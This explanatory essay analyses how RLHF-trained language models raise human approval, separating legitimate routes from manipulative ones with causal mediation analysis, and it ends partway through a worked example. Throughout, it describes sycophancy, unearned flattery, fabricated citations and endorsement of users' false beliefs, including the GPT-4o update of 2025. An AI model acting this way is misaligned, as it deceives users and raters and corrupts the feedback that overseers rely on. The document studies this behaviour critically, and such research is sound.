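# Separating legitimate from manipulative pathways by which AI models raise human approval

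## Approval as a training signal and the question of why it rises

Human approval shapes much of the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Approval is a human rater's favourable verdict on a model's response, which may be a score, a vote for that response over another, or a judgement that an answer is correct. Developers use approval to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and they also train models to win more of it. An approval gain is the increase in approval from the old version to the new one on the same prompts and from the same kind of raters.

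A gain in human approval may come from better work, flattery, confident prose that hides a mistake, or answers that match the rater's false beliefs. Causal mediation analysis, a family of statistical methods for dividing an effect among the routes that produce it, is one way to investigate how much of the gain came from each. Nobody appears to have published a complete breakdown of this kind for a real pair of models, though existing evidence covers parts of the problem.

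### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model on ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to train GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

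About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a second language model modified to take a prompt and a response and output a single number. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring responses more likely.

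Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. For each pair in which a contractor preferred y₁ to y₂, training pushes down the quantity

```
−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))
```

The Bradley-Terry model treats the gap between two responses' scores as the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The formula doesn't include the reason for the preference, so a vote for a correct answer moves the scores in the same way as a vote for a charming one.

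The score only approximates what people want, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for diverging too far from the model produced in the first step. Without a constraint like this, a model can score highly with text that nobody would want, which researchers call over-optimisation.

The method raised approval, with the contractors preferring the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Part of this preference plainly reflected better work. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So task quality, meaning how well a response does what the user asked when judged by a standard independent of the rater, rose along with approval. But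 the two models' responses also differed in manner, and the 85% win rate doesn't measure how much of the preference came from better work.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This makes it harder to tell whether approval rises by legitimate or manipulative means, because approval matters most as a training signal where quality is hardest to check independently.

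### The causal question

In experimental terms, replacing the old model with the new one is the treatment, and approval is the outcome. The total effect, which is the whole approval gain that the replacement causes, is fairly easy to measure. A developer gives both models the same prompts, assigns raters at random, and subtracts the old model's average approval from the new model's. This design addresses the concern that one model got easier prompts or kinder raters, but it doesn't show how the replacement raised approval.

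A causal graph makes the possible routes explicit. It draws variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. A small one will do here:

```
        +---> Q ---+
        |          |
        |          v
  M ----+---> P -> B ----> A
        |          ^       ^
        |          |       |
        +---> F ---+-------+
```

- M: the model, old or new
- Q: task quality
- P: persuasive presentation, such as confident wording, polish and a show of evidence
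- F: tone and flattery, including agreement that the user has not earned
- B: rater belief, meaning what the rater believes after reading, both about the subject and about how good the response is
- A: approval

Q, P, F and B are mediators, which means the model changes them and they in turn change approval. A pathway is any chain of arrows from M to A. In the graph, quality affects approval only through belief, since a rater can't reward a proof for being correct without believing that it is. Persuasive presentation affects the same belief, whether or not the proof is correct. Flattery may affect approval through belief, by making a response seem more competent, and it may also do so directly, by pleasing the rater. Judging whether any of these pathways is illegitimate requires a criterion that isn't in the graph.

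Leaving an arrow out of the graph is also an assumption, and some prompts need an extra arrow. If a user states something false, a better answer has to contradict them, so quality (Q) affects how agreeable the response is (F), and the graph needs an arrow from Q to F. The graph omits the rater's prior beliefs because the model did not cause them, although they affect the strength of every arrow into B.

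An intervention sets one variable directly and lets the rest respond. Observation is weaker evidence of cause because it can leave several explanations open. Suppose that in a log of conversations, the flattering responses have higher ratings. Flattery may have raised the ratings, or people who shared good drafts may have received both more praise and more useful comments, and the comments raised the ratings. Rewriting the same responses to remove only the flattery would be an intervention on flattery, and would show whether it raised the ratings.

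Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that a less accurate persona can earn more approval, but their experiment did not separate the mediators. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of standing instructions and randomly assigned 200 participants to discuss policy questions with one of the four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test, where a user kept pressing for wrong answers, it finished with 81.9% accuracy, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of its independent judgement.) Participants rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47.

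Random assignment makes the total effect believable. But the instructions changed agreement and tone together, as Naveed and Fain point out, so participants may have disliked being contradicted or may have disliked the persona's tone. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher on approval than the uninstructed model, which was already fairly sycophantic.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that raters reward agreement in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of unseen human choices correctly, about as well as a large reward model trained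 on the same data. With the other features held equal, agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The regression comes closer than a raw win rate to separating the routes to approval, because it compares responses that match on the other measured features. But the analysis is observational and uses labels from GPT-4, and a quality difference that the 23 features missed could be mistaken for an effect of agreement.

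In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared convincing sycophantic answers with truthful ones. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant of the time, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Human crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can hardly explain their mistakes, because they were not the users in the dialogue. They had no means of looking anything up, so it is more likely that a well-written falsehood convinced them, which is the route through P and B. Each sycophantic answer was the top pick out of 4,096 attempts, so the experiment is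 a stress test and provides little evidence about ordinary responses.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They objected that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and had a language model judge first whether the user's claim was valid and then how far each response endorsed it. They measured the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

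Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was right. On valid factual claims, raters favoured agreement by more than 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. On invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, they favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The pull towards flattery therefore depends heavily on who is rating and what they have been asked to do, so a figure from one set of raters will not apply to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also worry that training on a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

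Like the older data, experiments that deliberately vary sycophancy suggest that it raises approval. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. Using this effect to estimate how much of a new model's approval gain comes from sycophancy would also require measuring how much more sycophantic it is than the old model.

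### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Ratings that favor sycophancy do not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, while picking the best-scoring of several sampled responses reduced others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives conditions under which sycophancy should rise or fall.

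They start from a known result about ideal RLHF, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The trained model gives response y the probability

```
new(y) = base(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z
```

Here base(y) is the starting model's probability, β measures how hard training pushes towards reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g(y) be 1 if the response endorses it and 0 if it corrects it. Then the change in the rate of endorsement is exactly

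```
Cov( g(y), exp(β · r(y)) ) / Z
```

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own responses. Endorsement rises if the endorsing responses tend to carry the larger reward weights, and falls if the correcting ones do.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, endorsements score 1, corrections score 0.5, and β is 2. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the endorsement rate rises to 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72), or about 54%. Average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.77. If the reward model predicts raters' approval accurately, raters will prefer the new model, and the whole improvement on this prompt comes from endorsing the false belief more often.

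When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of averages, so endorsement rises if endorsing responses have the higher mean reward. Under strong optimisation, this comparison can mislead because a few endorsing responses with extremely high rewards may dominate the exponential. Optimisation also has very little endorsement to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief.

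The reward gap comes from the raters. For each pairing of an endorsing response with a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, and average these over pairings. If the reward model's formula fits the raters' choices, endorsements get the higher mean reward exactly when this average is positive. A simple majority for endorsement isn't enough. If raters choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb, the endorsement wins 54% of votes overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, which is slightly below zero, so corrections get the higher mean reward.

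To measure how often reward models favour endorsing a user's mistake, the researchers added a mistaken user suggestion to factual questions and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, when the researchers sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, endorsement became more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others.

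On most prompts, the reward favoured correction, and more optimisation would have helped. This fits the mixed results of 2023 fairly well. The derivation assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and the test responses came from a model instructed to endorse or correct, so the 30–40% figure is not an estimate of how often a deployed assistant gets worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

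The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, by the company's account, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". On Sunday the 27th OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

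OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

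Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response.

There is no reason to think the A/B test mismeasured approval. Users who tried the new version apparently did like it, so the total effect on approval was positive. Some of that approval may have been deserved, since the update also brought fresher data and changes to memory, but the test could not separate deserved approval from the rest.

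A developer in OpenAI's position would have needed to know what share of an approval gain would remain if only task quality had changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of ratings for an old version are favourable and 76% for a new one. If 72% of ratings were favourable for responses with the new version's task quality but the old version's tone and presentation, two of the six points, or a third of the gain, would remain. The share can be negative, when task quality falls but a more charming tone raises approval by more than the loss, or above 100%, when a better model is also blunter. Nobody can observe these hybrid responses directly, and the formal definitions differ on exactly what to hold fixed.

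## Which ways of winning approval count as manipulation

A researcher has to decide which pathways to approval are legitimate before estimating how much of an approval gain is legitimate. Most people would agree that explaining a correct answer clearly is legitimate and that inventing sources is illegitimate. But raters also respond to tone, praise and agreement, and philosophers disagree about whether these influences are manipulative.

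Manipulation is, roughly, influence by improper means that stop short of force or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) contrasts it with coercion and rational persuasion. It reports no agreement on what separates manipulation from other influences that are neither coercion nor rational persuasion, such as a harmless appeal to the emotions.

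### Persuasion, deception, flattery and style

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with facts and reasons they can weigh for themselves, such as the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can describe real recent crashes. Checking a response for false statements would therefore miss some manipulation.

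Flattery (unearned praise or agreement) deceives users who believe it, but not those who can tell that the praise is excessive and enjoy it anyway.

Style, which covers length, layout, wording and tone, may or may not be manipulative. Headings, for example, may help a rater follow a proof, suit the rater's taste, or make a thin answer look thorough. Researchers therefore have to ask how a particular feature raises approval instead of giving all style the same label.

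### Six test cases

Suppose that each of these responses gains approval from the feature that gives the case its name:

- **Clear explanation:** A user asks why a program crashes. The response finds the bug and explains it in steps that the rater can follow.
- **Courteous disagreement:** A user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The response politely corrects this and explains why.
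- **Deserved compliment:** A user asks for feedback on a well-argued essay, and the response accurately calls the argument strong.
- **Fabricated citations:** The response supports a medical claim with three papers that do not exist.
- **Confident tone:** The response answers a difficult tax question correctly and without hedging. The rater has no way to check it.
- **Fitted answer:** The rater wrongly believes that antibiotics cure flu, and the response recommends antibiotics for flu.

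### Five criteria

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means very few things would count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, which would change behaviour without any deliberation. None of the six responses does that. Even the fabricated citations depend on reasoning, since a rater who trusts a claim because three papers seem to support it is drawing a sensible conclusion from false evidence.

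The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation more broadly. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. In one of his examples, officials warn people that skipping a precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein counts this as mild manipulation. The warning is true and people can still think about it, but it alarms them more than the absolute numbers would.

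By his standard, the fabricated citations and the fitted answer are manipulative because each hides a fact the rater needs to judge well. The confident tone is borderline. It takes the place of reasons, but an expert answering a layperson's question often can't offer much more than confidence.

Other philosophers define manipulation as covert. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum call it hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Critics reply that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative but obvious. Carroll and colleagues defend covertness as a likely requirement, because someone who notices an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

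For ratings, the bigger problem is that covertness is too broad a criterion. People often don't notice how wording affects them, so even a courteous correction or a deserved compliment might count as manipulation if it raised approval unnoticed. Asking raters whether they noticed such an effect is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a sensible middle position, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that can backfire in particular cases.

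Some definitions require a hidden aim as well as hidden means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective the user doesn't know about. The added requirement matters for paid raters, who usually know that a response is competing for their approval even if they don't know how.

The trickery view focuses on what the influence does to the target's mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but argues that it fails too. One difficulty is that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative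 but don't trick anyone. Noggle's newer "Mistake Account" tries to include them by counting a choice against one's own better judgement as another kind of mistake that manipulators induce.

Most of the six cases are fairly clear if manipulation means trickery. The fabricated citations create a false belief about the evidence, even if the medical claim is true. The fitted answer strengthens the existing belief about antibiotics and adds the false belief that the response is good. The confident tone is acceptable if the model is as reliable as it sounds. The deserved compliment is acceptable too, though it could distract a rater if it appeared beside a poor bug fix.

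Supporters of the trickery view can also disagree about the fitted answer. In Noggle's original version, manipulators try to induce a state of mind that they regard as faulty. In other versions, it matters only whether the state is in fact faulty. If the model has learned the same error about antibiotics as the rater, its answer is an honest mistake under Noggle's version but manipulation under the others.

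Harm is the reason many people worry about manipulation, but using it as the criterion would exclude some cases that one can call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and one can call this manipulative without thinking that it hurts anybody. With ratings, the person influenced may also not be the person harmed. A contractor who approves the fitted answer may not have flu, but training on that vote could harm later users by making the model recommend antibiotics more often.

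The last criterion is whether raters would endorse the influence once they learned about it. Sunstein says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often what distinguishes manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. A developer could try this by telling raters how a response had won their approval and letting them vote again. Raters would presumably withdraw their approval of the fabricated citations. Their second vote on the fitted answer would depend on whether they accept that antibiotics don't cure flu, and some raters hold on to their false beliefs. An influence can also change what people value, and that change can lead them to approve of it afterwards.

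### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues discuss incentive and intent as well as covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. In causal terms, it has an incentive to control a variable when a path from its actions to its reward runs through that variable. Rater belief lies on such a path in the graph above, so RLHF gives a model an incentive to change what raters believe.

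This incentive is less useful for separating clear explanations from fabricated citations, since both increase reward by changing what raters believe, than for predicting where manipulation will appear. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn in practice. They suggest that confident language, for example, may persist because it leads raters to approve wrong answers.

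Intent is harder to establish. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a strange response that a model produces while exploring, and doesn't imply that the system is conscious or morally responsible. One test they review is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model because its picture of the world is implicit in its internal workings.

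Intent matters less for measuring a pathway than for assigning blame, because an approval gain averages over many prompts and isolated accidents contribute little to it. Some philosophers also think that carelessness is enough for manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals to people any reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. RLHF fits this description rather well, because its training formula rewards a vote whatever the reason behind it.

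### Where the criteria disagree

The table shows whether each case counts as manipulative ("Yes") under each of the five criteria. The first criterion uses Sunstein's standard.

| Case | Insufficient engagement of reason | Covertness | Trickery | Harm | Rater would object on learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Courteous disagreement | No | Possibly | No | No | No |
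| Deserved compliment | No | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Fabricated citations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on who relies on them | Yes |
| Confident tone | Borderline | Yes | No, if the model is as reliable as it sounds | No | Unclear |
| Fitted answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless intent matters and the model shares the error | Depends on who relies on it | Yes, if the rater accepts the correction |

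The criteria differ most on confident tone, which training on approval could easily produce. Suppose that in the hypothetical gain from 70% to 76% approval, clearer explanations contributed two points, fabricated citations one, and more confident wording of correct answers three. If the confidence was warranted, five of the six points are legitimate by the trickery criterion, but only two are by the covertness criterion.

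Even a researcher who has settled on one criterion may need a threshold. Sunstein thinks manipulation comes in degrees. If he is right, the researcher must also decide how much of it makes a pathway illegitimate.

### Why data can't supply the label

More ratings would make the estimates of two, one and three points more precise, but they wouldn't show which points to count as legitimate. The argument for this has four premises:

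1. The size of a pathway is a difference in average approval between two conditions, at least one of which may be hypothetical. A causal graph and suitable data determine that difference, given certain assumptions.
2. Calling a pathway legitimate means claiming that approval ought to rise in that way.
3. Two researchers can accept the same graph, data and estimates and still disagree about whether approval ought to rise in that way, without either of them making a factual mistake.
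4. If people can agree on all the causal facts and still disagree about the label, the causal facts do not determine the label.

So anyone who calculates a legitimate share must supply a criterion as well as data. The third premise is the most open to question, since an apparent disagreement about values may come from an unnoticed disagreement about facts. Research on causal fairness offers a good test of this premise, because researchers in that field have argued for years about which routes to count.

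Causal fairness researchers ask how a characteristic such as sex or race affects a decision. In hiring, sex may have a direct effect, when an employer treats otherwise identical applicants differently, and an indirect effect through qualifications. Judea Pearl used this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) and observed that discrimination cases target only the direct effect. A court had described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if only the employee's sex or race had been different.

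The label in this example comes from the law, and a policymaker with other aims may care about both effects. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* describes a policymaker choosing between gender-blind hiring and equal access to education. The direct effect measures how far gender-blind hiring could reduce the disparity, and the indirect effect measures the same for equal access to education, but deciding which disparities are unjust requires a separate judgment.

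Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" pathways, and say that which pathways are disallowed depends on the domain. A fitness test that more men than women pass may be a fair basis for hiring in construction, but not in accounting. The causal graph has the same arrows in both cases, from sex to the test result and from the result to the hiring decision.

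They also used their method to predict, from Florida records, which defendants would reoffend. Race could affect the prediction directly or through prior convictions, and "for illustration" they assumed the route through convictions was fair. In a model without a fairness constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct route. A researcher who thought conviction records reflected unequal policing would also count the route through convictions as unfair, and could get a different figure for discrimination from the same data.

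A dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s tests the third premise more closely. The university rejected women more often than men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) state that this effect of gender through department choice "is not unfair" before estimating anything. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) reaches a similar verdict if applicants control their choice, and presents it as a judgement. But *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), which Chiappa wrote with Luca Oneto, treats the same path as unfair if social pressure discouraged women from applying to certain departments.

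This difference is partly about why women chose the departments they did, but settling that factual question might not end the disagreement. Even if everyone agreed that social pressure had shaped women's choices, one person might hold the university responsible only for how it treated the applications it received, while another might think it should not pass on an injustice that began elsewhere. They would disagree only about the university's duty, which admissions data can't settle, so the third premise holds here.

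Methods in this field therefore require the analyst to supply the label. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), the user must decide whether each effect falls under "business necessity", a legal notion that permits some practices because they are relevant to the job. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) allows any set of forbidden pathways whose effects can be identified from the data, and does not defend a particular choice.

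Even employment law leaves room for dispute about which causal effects are prohibited. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) questions Pearl's view that the direct effect of sex captures what US employment law prohibits, and points to a provision that makes it unlawful for sex to be a "motivating factor" at all. Developers who want to classify ways of winning approval have no comparable body of law. They also can't declare one mediator permissible, as an employer might with qualifications, because clear explanations and fabricated citations both raise approval by changing what raters believe.

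### Truth as a neutral label

One objection is that approval has an obvious purpose, which is to identify good responses. A pathway could then count as legitimate if it helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones, and as manipulative if it makes them worse at it. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers:

```
tracking = (approval gain on correct answers)
           − (approval gain on wrong answers)
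```

Suppose clearer explanations raise approval of correct answers from 60% to 75% and lower approval of wrong answers from 40% to 35% by making the errors easier to see. The tracking score is the change for correct answers minus the change for wrong ones, so it is 15 − (−5), or 20 points. Now suppose a more confident tone raises approval of correct answers from 60% to 70% and of wrong answers from 40% to 55%. Its score is 10 − 15, or −5 points. These scores seem enough to classify clearer explanations as legitimate and the confident tone as manipulative, without a separate moral judgment.

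The proposal also has philosophical support. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

But the researcher supplied a criterion by choosing truth as the standard. Truth is a good standard for factual questions, and most people would probably accept it, but they would be agreeing about what approval ought to reward. The objection does show that a researcher who has chosen a measurable criterion can use data to do much of the sorting.

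Truth is a less useful test for a condolence letter, a poem or advice about leaving a job, because approval might reasonably depend on comfort, taste or the user's own goals. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for accounts like Gorin's. Reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and a definition has to specify which ones matter.

A model can also earn a good tracking score by bad means. If it attached fabricated citations only to correct answers, the citations would raise approval of those answers without affecting approval of wrong ones. The score would be positive, even though every rater who trusted the citations had approved a correct answer for a false reason. Counting this as manipulation requires the trickery criterion as well.

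The score also depends on which questions the test includes. A confident tone might score +8 on arithmetic, where a model sounds confident mainly when it is right, and −8 on tax law, where it sounds equally sure of every answer. If the model answers the same proportion correctly in both subjects, a test with three arithmetic questions for every tax question gives +4, and a test with the opposite mix gives −4.

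## Splitting an approval gain into direct and indirect effects

Researchers who mark every answer as either correct or wrong can calculate how much of an approval gain comes from better answers. The part that runs through correctness, the mediator, is an indirect effect, and the rest is a direct effect. An effect is direct if it bypasses the mediator under study, so when correctness is the only mediator, flattery, tidy formatting and clear explanations all count as direct.

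These invented figures describe an old and a new model that answer the same factual questions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 60% |
| Approval of correct answers | 80% | 90% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 40% | 60% |
| Average approval | 60% | 78% |

The old model's average approval rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, and the new model's is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, so the total effect is 18 points. The new model is right more often (60% of the time, up from 50%), but raters also approve a larger share of its correct answers (90%, up from 80%) and of its wrong answers (60%, up from 40%).

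### Defining the effects

Let M be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and let Q be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Q(m) is the correctness that model m achieves on a given prompt. A(m, q) is the approval that model m's response would get if someone set its correctness to q and left everything else about it alone. E[…] is an average over prompts and raters. In the total effect, each model keeps its own correctness:

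```
TE = E[ A(1, Q(1)) ] − E[ A(0, Q(0)) ]
```

The controlled direct effect fixes correctness at the same value for both models:

```
CDE(q) = E[ A(1, q) ] − E[ A(0, q) ]
```

If the approval rates in the table would hold under such an intervention, the controlled direct effect is 90 − 80 = 10 points for correct answers and 60 − 40 = 20 points for wrong ones. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces this kind of comparison to a 1986 paper by Robins.

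Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't generally give the indirect effect. Here it gives 8 points for correct answers and −2 for wrong ones, and neither figure is the part of the gain that came through correctness. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the subtraction works only when the treatment and the mediator don't interact, meaning that the treatment has the same effect at every level of the mediator. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* points out that, in general, a controlled direct effect doesn't have to be part of the total effect. In this example, the controlled direct effect for wrong answers is 20 points, more than the whole gain.

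There is no controlled indirect effect to use instead. Holding correctness constant blocks the path through correctness, but *Direct and Indirect Effects* points out that holding a variable constant cannot block a direct path.

Natural effects get around this problem. Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate them with a trial in which an anti-smoking programme reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. A researcher might ask what fraction of the benefit for the heart did not depend on blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, gave this kind of question a precise form by letting the mediator take whatever value it would have had without the treatment. For the two language models, this gives

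```
NDE = E[ A(1, Q(0)) ] − E[ A(0, Q(0)) ]
```

A(1, Q(0)) is the approval that would go to a hybrid response, which matches the new model's except that it is correct only when the old model's would have been. Robins and Greenland called the difference between this approval and the approval of the old model's response the pure direct effect. Pearl adopted their definition in 2001 and renamed it the natural direct effect.

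The natural indirect effect changes only correctness, and it has two versions because something has to be decided about the rest of the response:

```
NIE (rest as in the new model) = E[ A(1, Q(1)) ] − E[ A(1, Q(0)) ]
NIE (rest as in the old model) = E[ A(0, Q(1)) ] − E[ A(0, Q(0)) ]
```

Robins and Greenland kept the new treatment in place, while Pearl kept the old one.

Hybrid outcomes are the weak point of these definitions. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks that a strict follower of Karl Popper would call mediation analysis metaphysics, because no experiment can produce the hybrid outcome. The difficulty is smaller for language models, because a developer can run both models on every prompt and see both Q(0) and Q(1), whereas a doctor can rarely observe the same patient with and without treatment. But the developer still has no ratings of the hybrid responses,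 and Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which the same people receive both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

### The mediation formula

The mediation formula estimates the hybrid averages from ordinary ratings. Take a response that has model k's correctness and is otherwise like model m's. The derivation starts by dividing the prompts into those that model k gets right and those it gets wrong:

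```
E[ A(m, Q(k)) ] =   P(Q(k) = 1) · E[ A(m, 1) | Q(k) = 1 ]
                  + P(Q(k) = 0) · E[ A(m, 0) | Q(k) = 0 ]
```

This is simply the law of total probability. The next step assumes that model k's success on a prompt gives no further information about how raters would respond to model m's answer once its correctness is set. The conditions after the vertical bars can then go:

```
E[ A(m, Q(k)) ] = P(Q(k) = 1) · E[ A(m, 1) ] + P(Q(k) = 0) · E[ A(m, 0) ]
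```

Finally, observed rates replace the hypothetical ones. Write p(k) for the share of model k's answers that are correct, and a(m, 1) and a(m, 0) for the approval rates of model m's correct and wrong answers. Then

```
E[ A(m, Q(k)) ] = p(k) · a(m, 1) + (1 − p(k)) · a(m, 0)
```

The last two steps can fail, for instance if difficult prompts both cause mistakes and make raters harder to please. When they hold, subtracting one average from another gives the natural effects:

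```
NDE    = p(0) · [a(1,1) − a(0,1)] + (1 − p(0)) · [a(1,0) − a(0,0)]

NIE(m) = [p(1) − p(0)] · [a(m,1) − a(m,0)]
```

In NIE(m), m indicates the model whose approval rates are held fixed. The direct effect is an average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the old model is right and wrong. The indirect effect is the change in correctness multiplied by the extra approval that a correct answer gets over a wrong one. *The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) gives the general version, which sums over all the mediator's values instead of just right and wrong, and does not assume that the effects are linear.

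### Accounting for the 18 points

The formula gives an average for each combination of correctness and approval rates:

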